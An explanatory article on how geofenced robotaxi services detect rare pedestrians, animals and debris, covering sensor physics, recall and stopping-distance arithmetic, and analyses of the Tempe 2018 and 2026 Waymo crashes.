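# Detecting rare pedestrians, animals and debris in geofenced driverless services, and how operators test it

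## How a driverless car detects objects, and what a service area fixes

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, carries passengers with nobody at the controls. As of December 2026, several companies run robotaxis commercially, mostly in American and Chinese cities, and each keeps its cars inside mapped zones. The company knows a zone's streets in great detail before service begins, but it cannot know in advance what will be on them. Nearly always, the cars encounter other cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Sooner or later, though, they will encounter a child crossing the road in a costume, a grey cat crossing at night or a ladder falling off a van. The perception system must detect all of these. It consists of the sensors and software that turn raw measurements into a list of objects around the car.

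### One object, from sensor to brake

Suppose a dog steps off the kerb at dusk, 60 metres ahead of the car.

A camera records the light the dog reflects in fine detail and colour, but it does not measure distance directly, so software has to infer how far away the dog is. Lidar measures distance by timing the return of its own laser pulses. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American service, says its units send out millions of pulses in all directions. Light makes the 120-metre round trip to the dog in 0.4 microseconds, and half that time multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance. Each returning pulse becomes one point in a three-dimensional picture, and a small animal far away may account for only a few points. Radar measures distance in a similar way with radio waves, and the shift in the echo's frequency also shows how fast an object is approaching or receding.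 A dog crossing at right angles to the beam has almost no speed towards or away from the radar, so its echo is easy to confuse with those of nearby parked cars and railings.

Waymo (2026) says that the three sensors compensate for one another's weaknesses, that lidar and radar keep working when rain or dirt limits a camera's view, and that short-range lidars add accurate distances to the camera images. Waymo is describing its own product and gives no detection figures. The dispute over whether a car needs lidar at all is largely about what cameras can do in poor light.

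The measurements then go to a detector, a neural network trained on recorded scenes in which the objects were already marked. For each object it detects, the network outputs a box (position, size and heading), a class from a fixed list such as "car", "pedestrian" or "animal", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. For the dog, this might be a box 80 centimetres long, the class "animal" and a score of 0.42. The scores may not match real probabilities unless engineers have checked them against data and corrected them. Without that correction, the share of real animals among "animal" boxes that score 0.42 could be well above or well below 42%.

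The software then keeps the boxes that score above a threshold and drops the rest. A threshold of 0.5 removes the dog from the list, while a threshold of 0.3 keeps it, along with some shadows and paper bags. Much of what the car does next depends on this setting, and engineers can choose a different value for each class of object.

The detector produces new boxes many times a second, and a tracker links the boxes from successive moments into one object with a speed and a history. Trackers commonly wait for a few consistent detections before they accept a new object. This filters out flickering errors but adds a delay. At ten updates a second, three updates take 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 30 miles per hour covers four metres. The tracker also has to keep track of an object when something passes in front of it. In a crash on May 8, 2026, which AutoSpies (2026) recounts from Waymo's filing,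 a Waymo car stopped on a police officer's hand signal. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer, and the car rolled forward and collided with another vehicle. The system failed to keep information it had and needed, but the account does not establish whether the tracker lost the officer or a later stage lost his instruction.

Prediction software estimates where each tracked object could go over the next few seconds, usually as several possible paths with a probability for each. The object's class matters a good deal because a dog, unlike a cardboard box, may turn round halfway across the road. A planner then chooses the car's path and speed.

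The planner can make the wrong decision even when perception has worked. Waymo submitted *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, to open a safety recall (a manufacturer's formal correction of a safety defect, which may be a software update). The defect was that on faster roads a Waymo car could detect a flooded lane that might be too deep to cross, and slow down without stopping. Whether a car hits an object is therefore not proof of whether it detected the object. A car may also pass a dog safely without detecting it, because the dog moved out of the way.

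This is the textbook layout, and operators say little publicly about their own versions. Waymo's help page *A suite of sensors means safer rides, safer roads* summarizes the whole chain as "Sense, Solve, Go". Some developers, including Tesla, train most of the chain as a single network that turns camera images into steering and braking, in which the boxes and scores may exist only as a by-product. The stages are still useful as a list of the points where a system can lose an object.

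### Recall rate, precision and false alarms

Suppose a recording contains 100 real objects, all marked by hand. The detector finds 90 of them. It also raises 10 false alarms, meaning it reports an object where there is nothing that matters to driving.

- The **recall rate** is the share of real objects that the system detects: 90 / 100 = 90%.
- **Precision** is the share of reported objects that are real: 90 / (90 + 10) = 90%.

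The two figures are equal here only by coincidence. If engineers lower the threshold, the detector might find 95 of the objects and raise 45 false alarms, which gives a recall rate of 95% and a precision of 95 / 140, or about 68%. Raising the threshold lowers the recall rate and raises precision. False alarms are also dangerous on the road, because if a car brakes hard for a patch of steam, the driver behind may run into it. Average precision, the score that research papers quote most often, summarises this trade-off in one number, the area under the curve of precision against recall rate as the threshold varies. A perfect detector scores 1.

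A single recall rate for all objects can hide failures on a rare type. Suppose 4 of the 100 objects were animals, and all 4 were among the 10 misses. Recall is still 90% overall, but it is zero for animals.

### What the geofence fixes and what it leaves open

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of roads, speeds, hours, light and weather in which a driverless system is meant to work. The service area is the geofenced part of it, the mapped zone that a driverless car may not leave. (A geofence is a boundary on a digital map; the software plans no route across it.)

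The service area determines which streets the cars use and therefore which speed limits apply. The operator can also map those streets beforehand, including their lanes, kerbs, crossings and traffic lights, so that the software can compare its measurements with the map. Hours and weather limits are part of the ODD rather than the boundary, but the operator sets them in much the same way and can change them quickly.

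Several examples come from the past year. Tesla's service in Austin, Texas, opened in June 2025 with hours from 6am to midnight. Its closing time moved from 10pm to 11pm in October 2026, as Popa (2026) reported in *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night*. That week Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the main problem the company was trying to solve was how to avoid running over pets that are hard to see in the dark. Waymo first responded to the flooding defect by tightening its weather limits and updating its maps, and every affected vehicle had this interim fix by April 20, 2026, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026). In November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had entered active construction zones, and Waymo then halted freeway driving nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls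 self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. In each Waymo case the company narrowed the ODD while still working on a permanent remedy. Narrowing the ODD is quick, but it only keeps the car out of the situation and doesn't improve the software's ability to handle it.

A map records where a lane is, but as the freeway episode shows, it goes out of date when a road crew closes that lane with cones. Waymo's filing, as summarized by AutoSpies, lists eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9.

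A service area's boundary does not determine who or what enters the road. Dogs slip their leads and vans shed their loads inside it as they do outside. The operator can make such encounters less frequent but cannot rule them out. An area without freeways keeps the car from meeting debris at freeway speed, and one that stops short of woodland will have fewer deer. Closing at 11pm avoids some hours of darkness, though only a minority of them in winter. The frequencies change again whenever the operator enlarges the area or extends the hours.

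### Who runs the services at the end of 2026

Waymo has the largest American driverless fleet. Its two November safety recalls cover 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. That figure counts cars with the affected software, so fewer will be on the road on a given day. On September 1 the service covered 13 metropolitan regions. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites a Bloomberg breakdown that puts the service area at more than 900 square kilometres in Phoenix and 130 in Dallas. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data in Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Nearly half the miles carry no passenger, but the cars encounter animals and debris on those miles too.

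The newest Waymo cars carry 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and microphones for detecting sirens. Waymo (2024) claims these cars have a view of up to 500 metres around the vehicle. The older Jaguar cars have 29 cameras. Waymo says the newer cars need fewer cameras to cover the same surroundings because they use a new 17-megapixel image sensor.

Tesla relies on cameras alone. It dropped radar in 2021 and has never sold a car with lidar, as Popa notes. Teslarati's *Tesla exec hints at a wild fix for Robotaxi's biggest weather problem* (2026) counts eight cities, as of November 9, where Tesla's robotaxis run with no safety driver on board. Their service areas range from 24 square miles in Tampa to about 440 in Austin. These figures don't show how many cars serve each area. The Next Web's own tracking found about 17 cars in Austin in August, but Tesla did not supply that figure.

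Amazon-owned Zoox builds a vehicle with no steering wheel and equips it with cameras, lidar, radar and thermal cameras. It serves the public in parts of San Francisco and Las Vegas and has carried more than a million riders there, according to the L.A. Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026). In Santa Monica, only employees and their friends and families can ride so far. In July, NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption, capped at 2,500 cars a year, that lets it charge for rides, according to Popa's *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides* (2026).

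The main Chinese operators combine cameras, lidar and radar, as Waymo does. The search company Baidu (2026) reported that its service, Apollo Go, had reached 30 cities by October 2026 and had driven about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter. The 30 cities include places such as London, where Baidu (2026) announced in July that it was beginning tests with safety operators on board. "Autonomous" kilometres also include driving with staff in the car. In August, Baidu (2026) gave a running total of over 350 million, of which it described over 240 million as fully driverless. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, according to its chief financial officer in am730's *小馬智行第三季業績 股東應佔虧損按年跌14%*, though some may still run with staff on board. The company aims for 3,500 by the end of the year, and Asianet Newsable's *Why Is PONY Stock Rising In Pre-Market?* (2026) puts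 its connected operating area in Guangzhou at more than 1,000 square kilometres.

### Rare classes

Fleet size matters for perception because it determines how often anyone records an unusual object. The natural unit is the encounter: one complete meeting between the car and an object, from first possible sight to passing or contact. If a fleet has *N* encounters with a class of object over *M* miles, the rate per million miles is

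*r* = 1,000,000 × *N* / *M*

and a rare class is one for which *r* is so low that recorded examples are few. There is no agreed cut-off, but one encounter per million miles is a useful marker. Waymo writes of "one-in-a-million events" that its cars regularly meet while driving millions of miles a week, and the arithmetic bears this out. At two million miles a week the fleet as a whole would have about two encounters a week with a class at that rate. Spread the same miles evenly over 4,488 cars, and each car would have one encounter in about 43 years. So an operator can learn about rare classes only by pooling what its cars record. Even then a year yields roughly a hundred encounters, which differ in distance, light and much else, and how much a hundred encounters can prove is a statistical question.

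The rate also depends on how narrowly one defines the class. Pedestrians are among the most common things a city car encounters, but pedestrians lying in the roadway are very rare, and a system's recall for pedestrians in general is weak evidence of its recall for those lying down. The rate also varies by place and date. Children in costume, for example, are rare for most of the year but common on the pavement on October 31.

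Three groups of rare classes matter most for a driverless service. **Uncommon pedestrians** are people whose outline, height, posture or movement differs from a walking adult's, such as a small child in a costume, a wheelchair user or someone who has fallen. **Animals** range from kittens to horses, and many move fast and change direction without warning. **Debris** is anything on the road that should not be there, such as a ladder, a mattress or a strip of tyre. Much debris fits no class on the detector's list, so developers also use class-agnostic detection, which registers that something occupies a piece of road without identifying it.

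## What it means to detect something reliably

A recall rate measures the share of objects in a recording that a detector finds. Detecting a dog in the road reliably also requires the system to identify the dog and keep track of it, and to do all of this early enough for the car to avoid it. If the system fails at any of these steps or completes them too late, the car can hit the dog.

### Four links

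If the dog's score stays below the threshold, the system fails to detect it. No box reaches the tracker, and the planner treats the road as empty.

The system has to classify an object accurately enough to predict what it will do next. Mistaking a fox for a dog is harmless, but mistaking a dog for a litter bin can do harm because prediction software treats bins as stationary. A concrete block in the lane only needs to be classified as something solid.

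The system also has to keep track of the dog when it passes behind a parked van, or when the detector misses it for a few updates. If the tracker drops the dog and later picks it up as a new object, it loses the dog's speed and direction and needs several more updates to work them out again.

Finally, a perfect track of the dog is worth little if it starts five metres from the bumper.

Because each link depends on the ones before it, their success rates multiply:

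*P*(success) = *P*(notice) × *P*(name, once noticed) × *P*(keep track, once named) × *P*(in time, given the rest)

If each of the four links works 99% of the time, all four work in about 96% of encounters (0.99⁴), so about one encounter in 25 goes wrong somewhere. Not all of these failures end in a collision, since the dog may turn back or the car may already be slowing for a red light. But a company's 99% figure for its detector covers only detection, not the other three links.

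### How early is early enough

A car that has to stop for something in its lane first travels some way before the brakes bite, and then some way while braking. If *v* is its speed, *t* the delay and *a* the deceleration, the distance it needs is

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

A car travelling at 25 mph (11.2 metres per second) stops in 16 metres if it begins braking after a delay of 0.5 seconds and decelerates at 6 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. It covers 5.6 metres during the delay and 10.4 while braking.

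| Speed | During the delay | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 5.6 m | 10.4 m | 16 m |
| 35 mph | 7.8 m | 20.4 m | 28 m |
| 45 mph | 10.1 m | 33.7 m | 44 m |
| 65 mph | 14.5 m | 70.4 m | 85 m |

Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so stopping from 45 mph takes nearly three times the distance that stopping from 25 mph does. The half-second allowance is also tight, because it has to cover everything from light reaching the sensor to the brakes taking effect, and the tracker's wait for three updates takes 0.3 seconds of it.

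A slightly late detection costs more than one might expect. If the object is a distance *s* ahead when the system detects it, and *s* is too short for a full stop, the car arrives at a speed *u* given by

*u*² = *v*² − 2*a*(*s* − *vt*)

At 45 mph the car needs 44 metres to stop. If it has only 40 metres, it hits the object at 15 mph, and if it has only 30, it hits at 29 mph. A braking car loses more speed per metre towards the end of the stop, so detecting an object even a few metres late can greatly increase the impact speed.

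Steering around the object may need less room than stopping if the next lane is free. But the lane may be occupied, so stopping distance is the safer standard for judging perception.

### Frames and encounters

Developers commonly score a detector on each frame (one update from the sensors). Suppose a detector has 90% recall per frame and a dog is in view for ten frames, or one second. If misses were independent, the chance of missing the dog in all ten frames would be 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, and 90% recall would be enough.

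Detecting an object in one frame is not enough if the tracker waits for three detections in a row. Even if errors are independent from frame to frame, the chance that ten frames contain no such run is about 0.5%, or one encounter in 200.

Independence itself is the larger problem. Suppose that 1% of dogs are invisible to the detector in every frame, perhaps because nothing like them was in its training data. More frames do not help with those dogs, so the system misses at least 1% of encounters however long each one lasts. The frame score need not show it. Each of the three detectors below has a recall rate of 90% per frame:

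| What the detector misses | Chance of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|
| A random tenth of frames, the same for every object | 0.00000001% |
| 1% of objects in every frame, the others at random | 1% |
| 10% of objects in every frame, the others never | 10% |

If *rᵢ* is the recall rate per frame for object *i*, and frames are otherwise independent, the share of encounters in which the system misses the object in all *n* frames is the average of (1 − *rᵢ*)ⁿ over the objects. The hardest objects dominate this average because each object's miss rate is raised to the power *n*. Whenever recall rates differ between objects, the true share is higher than the one calculated from the average recall rate, and with ten frames it can be higher by many orders of magnitude.

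In real driving, errors in successive frames are strongly correlated. At 25 mph the car moves 1.1 metres between frames, so ten successive frames give much the same view of a dog, against the same background, in the same light and through the same dirt on the lens. The same network processes every frame, so any gap in its training is present each time. Ten such frames may be worth one or two independent observations. A second type of sensor adds a more independent observation, but only where the two sensors fail for different reasons. A parked lorry, for example, blocks both camera and lidar.

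As the car approaches, the dog takes up more of the image and returns more lidar points, so the system eventually finds most objects that it misses at long range. A correlated error is therefore more often a late detection than a complete miss, and frame scores are bad at showing lateness. If a car approaches an object at a steady 45 mph from 60 metres away, the recording might have about 30 frames, of which only the first eight lie beyond the 44-metre stopping distance. A detector that misses those eight and finds the object in the other 22 scores 73%, the same as one that misses eight frames scattered along the approach. The scattered misses would probably do little harm, but missing the first eight leaves the car without enough room to stop.

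A useful measure of detection on the road has to count encounters. For a given class of object, speed and set of conditions, it is the share of encounters in which the system has detected the object and classified it well enough to predict its movement before the car comes within stopping distance, and then tracks it until the car has passed. Operators are not required to use this definition, and it does not deal well with objects that first come into view when the car is already too close. The definition can be tested against three crashes.

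### Tempe, 2018: noticed for 5.6 seconds

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system, with a safety operator at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the software classified her and published the findings in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The distances here are estimated from the car's speed, which stayed at 43 to 45 mph until the last second.

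| Before impact | Distance | Class given | Movement expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 110 m | vehicle (from radar) | not yet in the car's path |
| 5.2 s | 102 m | other (from lidar) | none |
| 4.2 s | 82 m | vehicle | none |
| 3.9 to 2.7 s | 76 to 52 m | switches between vehicle and other | none, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | 50 m | bicycle | none, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 28 m | other | none |
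| 1.2 s | 22 m | bicycle | into the car's path |

Radar detected the pedestrian at two and a half times the distance the car needed to stop, and the system kept detecting her until the impact, so a missed detection did not cause the crash. If each frame had been scored only on whether the system detected her, regardless of the class it assigned, the score would have been close to perfect.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its changing classifications also disrupted its tracking. Each time it assigned her a new class, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path. An object with no history appears stationary, so the system kept restarting its prediction as if she were not moving, although she had been walking steadily across the road. The design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

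At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away, and a correct prediction would have left just enough room to stop. By 1.2 seconds, when the system finally predicted a collision, the car could no longer stop in time. With the delay and braking assumed above, it would still have hit her at about 33 mph. Uber had built in a one-second pause before any emergency response, so that false alarms would not trigger hard braking, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

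The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. A driverless car has no operator to step in, so the software failures matter more there. The software involved is now old. Uber sold its self-driving unit to another developer, Aurora, at the end of 2020, and today's detectors use a later generation of networks. But the crash still shows that a system can be scored as detecting a person in every frame of a fatal encounter.

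### Santa Monica, January 2026: as soon as she was visible

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody on board hit a nine-year-old girl outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on footage from a school surveillance camera and the car's cameras. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the right rear door of the last one and ran across the road between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo car, approaching at 17 mph, braked but struck her near its right front headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb.

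She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance, according to the NTSB. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Santa Monica police say first responders did a check and did not report any injuries.

Waymo wrote in *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its technology detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The company has published work on this kind of model since at least *benchmarking av safety* (2022), which introduced a framework for analysing how quickly people respond when a crash is imminent. It is unclear whether that framework produced the 14 mph figure.

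Waymo's figures imply that its car began to brake about a third of a second before an attentive person would have, if both brake at 6 metres per second squared. At that rate, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 4.2 metres and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes about 1.5. A car at 17 mph covers the 2.7-metre difference in about a third of a second. That lead is plausible for a machine that was already monitoring the gap, but the comparison comes from the company whose car hit the child, and outsiders have to rely on Waymo's account of the model's inputs.

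The argument since then has been about the 17 mph. Waymo's comparison assumes a human driver at the same speed in the same place, so it leaves out anything that driver might have done beforehand. Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for decades, objects to this in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, arguing that such claims are unconvincing once one considers how a careful and competent driver would have reacted to the risk in the surroundings. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* compares the two benchmarks. Measuring the car against an always-attentive driver tests its reaction time, while measuring it against a careful and competent one tests whether it had slowed down before any child ran out, given the double-parked vehicles, the crossing guard and the children in plain view.

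If Waymo's figures are right, the car could have stopped completely in the distance it took to brake from 17 to 6 mph if it had been going √(17² − 6²), or 15.9 mph. Harder or gentler braking doesn't change that result, provided the braking is steady, and allowing for a reaction delay raises it slightly. The estimate assumes that the girl would have appeared at the same distance, which may not hold, because a slower car would have reached the gap later and met her somewhere else, or not at all. Still, it puts the dispute at one or two mph, which is less than either side's rhetoric suggests.

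The crash happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, and the car was traveling well under that. But the crash site was only about 40 feet past the end of an adjoining 15 mph zone, which the car would have left roughly two seconds before the impact. The NTSB's account doesn't include the car's speed in that zone.

The definition of reliability given earlier can't settle this case, since the girl came into view inside the distance the car needed to stop. A better detector would have gained very little. What remains is speed, and the stopping formula can be turned round to give the highest speed from which a car can stop for something that appears a distance *s* ahead:

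*v* = −*at* + √(*a*²*t*² + 2*as*)

With the same delay and braking, a car can travel at up to 12 mph and still stop before a gap 5 metres ahead, or up to 19 mph if the gap is 10 metres ahead. City traffic would barely move if cars kept to these limits at every parked van, so a driver has to judge where someone is likely to run out. A recall rate for visible pedestrians doesn't measure this judgement, which requires the system to detect the crossing guard, the other children and the queue outside a school, and the planner to treat them as reasons to slow down for a child it cannot see.

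The same question is central to the American regulator's inquiry. On January 28, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), covering an estimated 3,067 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system. NHTSA is asking whether the car exercised appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, how the system is meant to behave in and around school zones, and what the car did after the impact. NHTSA places the girl behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign. That difference might affect how much warning the scene offered, since double parking outside a school is a familiar sign that children are getting out, while a line at a stop sign is more ordinary.

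The NTSB published its preliminary account on March 3 and had not determined a probable cause by early September. A Reuters report that Claims Journal carried on November 23 mentioned both inquiries but gave no outcome for either.

### May 2026: an officer behind the traffic

In the collision of May 8, a Waymo car obeyed an officer's signal to stop, then drove on after other vehicles hid him. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, citing the filing for the resulting safety recall (number 26E087), reports that the car had stopped completely at the stop line, that it moved off when the intersection appeared clear, and that the vehicle it collided with came out from behind a large obstruction. Within a few seconds, obstructions had blocked the car's view of the officer and then of the traffic he was controlling.

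The car obeyed the signal, so noticing and naming had both worked. The failure was in keeping track. A track has to carry more than a position, because even if the tracker had stored the location of the person behind the passing cars, that would not have helped unless the system also kept the person's instruction to wait. It remains unclear which stage lost the instruction.

Engineers have to decide how long the system should keep tracking an object it can no longer detect. If that time is too short, the system loses track of an officer directing traffic when a bus blocks the view. If it is too long, the car waits for people who have already left, and these outdated tracks cause false alarms. An officer's instruction to stop is easier to handle than a wandering dog, because it holds until somebody withdraws it or the officer leaves. The car should therefore stay stopped until one of those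 things happens, even if the intersection is clear.

Frame scores can also miss this failure, because test recordings often don't count objects while they are completely hidden, as the officer was behind the cross-traffic. A detector could score 100% on the frames in which he was visible, and the car could still drive into the intersection. An encounter-based measure catches the failure, as long as the encounter runs until the car has safely passed him.

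A crash report that Waymo sent to NHTSA in May probably describes the same collision, although the public version withholds the day. In the copy on Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stops at an intersection where police are directing traffic, moves off once the cross-traffic has cleared, and collides at 8 mph with a car that an officer had directed into the intersection. Nobody reported an injury, but both cars needed a tow. The report mentions the officers and their instructions to the other driver, but it omits the signal to stop and the blocked view, which are the facts that identify the collision as a failure of memory.

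Those facts became public with the safety recall in November, after the repair was complete. TecnoAndroid dates the first software updates to mid-September, and Claims Journal reports that the last cars were updated on November 6, almost six months after the crash. The recall became public so late partly because NHTSA and Waymo had been discussing how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control. For anyone measuring detection from outside, the missing facts matter more than the delay, because someone sorting crashes by cause with only the May report would have had no reason to count this one as a perception failure.

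## Light, colour, size and weather

In all three of those crashes, the sensors registered the person once nothing blocked the view. A small animal on a dark street is harder to detect because the sensor data may contain very little trace of it. Elon Musk gave an extreme example in a post dated October 3, 2026, about what Tesla still had to solve for night driving: the company was "literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark" (quoted in Lambert, 2026, *Musk admits Tesla Robotaxi struggles to see pets at night. Lidar doesn't*).

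Such a kitten is small, low in contrast and badly lit, so it makes a useful numerical example. Suppose it is 0.2 metres high and 0.3 metres long, and stands side-on in the car's lane. The relevant distances are the car's stopping distances, which range from 16 metres at 25 mph to 85 metres at 65 mph.

### Size

The number of lidar points or camera pixels that land on an object depends on the angle it fills, which in degrees is about 57.3 times its size divided by its distance. At 16 metres the kitten fills 0.72° by 1.07°. A lidar whose beams are 0.1° apart in both directions puts about 7.2 × 10.7 = 77 points on it. A camera with 3,840 pixels across a 120° view has 32 pixels per degree, so its image of the kitten is about 23 pixels high and 34 long.

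| Distance | Stopping distance from | Lidar points | Camera pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 m | 25 mph | 77 | 23 × 34 |
| 28 m | 35 mph | 25 | 13 × 20 |
| 44 m | 45 mph | 10 | 8 × 12 |
| 85 m | 65 mph | 3 | 4 × 6 |

These are round figures for illustration, not Tesla's or Waymo's specifications. Real lidars often pack their beams more tightly near the horizon, and a camera with a narrower view has more pixels per degree. But for any sensor of this kind, both counts fall with the square of the distance, so a faster car, which must decide from farther away, has far less data to use. An adult 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide would get about 144 lidar points at 44 metres, 14 times as many as the kitten.

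Radar performs worse. Many automotive radars can't separate objects less than about a degree apart, which is 77 centimetres at 44 metres. The kitten's weak echo merges with reflections from the road around it. If the kitten is crossing, it has almost no speed along the beam to distinguish it from the road. Lambert names lidar and radar together as the sensors that handle this case, but radar probably adds little for an animal this small.

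### Light and contrast

A camera has to separate the kitten from the road by brightness or colour. Call the brightness of the kitten *L*ₖ and that of the road *L*ᵣ. The contrast is

*C* = |*L*ₖ − *L*ᵣ| / *L*ᵣ

so a kitten 5% brighter or darker than the asphalt has *C* = 0.05.

Each pixel collects photons, the individual packets of light, for a fraction of a second. If a road pixel collects *N* of them on average, a kitten pixel collects about *CN* more or fewer. Photons arrive at random, though, and the count in any one pixel varies by about √*N* from one exposure to the next even when nothing in the scene changes. The signal-to-noise ratio per pixel is the difference divided by this variation:

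*CN* / √*N* = *C*√*N*

With *C* = 0.05 and *N* = 100, the difference is 5 photons and the noise is 10, so a single pixel has a ratio of only 0.5, which makes it nearly useless by itself. But the kitten covers 8 × 12 = 96 pixels at 44 metres, and adding them up multiplies the ratio by √96, to about 5. Imaging engineers often use 5 as the minimum for reliably picking an object out of noise, a rule of thumb called the Rose criterion. In this example, the camera can therefore only just detect the kitten at 44 metres.

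On a street with no lamps, the light comes from the car's headlights, and it too weakens with the square of the distance. If each pixel gets 100 photons from a surface 44 metres away, it gets about 760 when the same surface is 16 metres away. A kitten at 16 metres is therefore brighter in the image than one at 44 metres, as well as larger.

| Distance | Pooled ratio, *C* = 0.05 | Pooled ratio, *C* = 0.02 |
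|---|---|---|
| 16 m | 37 | 15 |
| 28 m | 12 | 4.8 |
| 44 m | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| 85 m | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The kitten with 2% contrast reaches a ratio of 5 only when it is about 27 metres away. At that distance, a car at 25 mph has ample room to stop, a car at 35 mph needs one more metre, and a car at 45 mph hits the kitten at a little over 30 mph. A camera can therefore be adequate at one speed limit and inadequate at a higher one, for the same animal in the same light.

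This calculation is optimistic in assuming that the 96 pixels to add up are already known and that the asphalt is perfectly even. Real roads have tar seams, oil stains and patches that differ from their surroundings by more than 5%, and more light makes those clearer too. The calculation also assumes 100 photons. With 10, every ratio in the table falls to about a third.

In other respects, treating a kitten as a uniform grey rectangle makes detection look harder than it is. A real kitten casts a shadow, its coat has paler patches, and its eyes reflect headlights straight back if it faces the car. Several successive frames together also contain more light than one, provided the software can align them.

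Colour helps less at night than by day. A ginger kitten differs from asphalt in both hue and brightness, but each pixel in a colour camera sits behind a filter that passes only part of the light, so noise soon hides colour differences as the light fades. The same problem applies to a pedestrian's dark clothing or skin tone, where a missed detection is more serious.

Longer exposures collect more photons but smear the image. A kitten running across the road at 3 metres per second moves 6 centimetres in a 20-millisecond exposure. At a distance of 16 metres, where the kitten is 34 pixels long, that is a smear of about 7 pixels. Doubling the exposure improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 1.4 but doubles the smear. The car's movement can cause more smear than the kitten's. If the car is turning at 20 degrees per second, the whole picture shifts by 13 pixels in those 20 milliseconds,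 which is more than the length of the kitten at 44 metres.

Headlights also have a limited reach. Dipped beams point slightly downwards to avoid dazzling oncoming drivers, and much of their useful light lands within the first 50 or 60 metres. They light a kitten better than a pedestrian, whose head and chest may be above the beam.

Glare adds noise to the image without adding information about the object. If an oncoming car's headlights scatter an extra 900 photons into each pixel, the kitten and the road still differ by 5 photons, but the noise rises from 10 to √1000, or about 32. The pooled signal-to-noise ratio at 44 metres drops from 4.9 to 1.5. A low sun can saturate the pixels, so the camera records only white.

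### What photon counting could do

In the same week, Musk said that cameras can see very well in the dark "when the AI is doing the photon count", according to Potter's *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*.

Such a claim usually means that the network works on the sensor's raw counts. Most cameras first turn those counts into a picture for human viewers by brightening some areas, smoothing away noise and compressing the result. Smoothing can easily wipe out a 5% difference across a patch of 8 by 12 pixels. A network that uses the raw counts avoids this loss, and the gain could be large on dark streets.

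But it cannot extract more from the counts than *C*√*N* allows. If the kitten matches the road exactly, *C* is zero and the camera cannot distinguish them, however many photons it collects. So whether Musk is right depends on the contrast, the light and the speed. In the example, the margin is wide at 25 mph even with 2% contrast, but there is no margin at 45 mph with 5% contrast. Potter takes the remark to describe what the software might achieve in ideal conditions, rather than how the Austin fleet runs now. Tesla is more cautious in its manuals, which, according to Globes, warn that unlit or poorly lit roads can impair what the cameras record.

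### What lidar measures in the dark

Lidar emits its own light and measures distance, so it can distinguish a grey object from a grey road. If the unit sits 2 metres above the road, a beam that just clears the kitten's back at 44 metres hits the asphalt at about 49 metres. A slightly lower beam hits the top of the kitten and gives a distance nearly 5 metres shorter than it would on an empty road. Automotive lidars typically measure distance to within a few centimetres, so the difference is much larger than the error. Lambert writes that lidar works the same at midnight as at noon, though if anything it works a little better at midnight because sunlight adds noise to its detector.

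Dark surfaces reflect less of the lidar pulse. For a surface large enough to fill the beam, the returning energy is proportional to its reflectivity divided by the square of its distance. A lidar that can just detect a 10% reflective surface at 200 metres can therefore detect a 5% surface at up to 200 × √0.5, or 141 metres, and a very dark 2.5% surface at up to 100 metres. Even a black kitten at 44 metres is well within that 100-metre range. The weaker return matters more for a strip of black tyre on a freeway.

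A kitten returns too few lidar points to identify it. Ten points show that something about the size of a shoebox is on the road, but a crumpled paper bag would produce much the same ten. If the kitten crouches to half its height, it returns only about five. If the car brakes hard for every such cluster, it will raise many false alarms, but if it ignores them, it will run over kittens. The camera image, though poor, may be the only way to tell a kitten from a bag.

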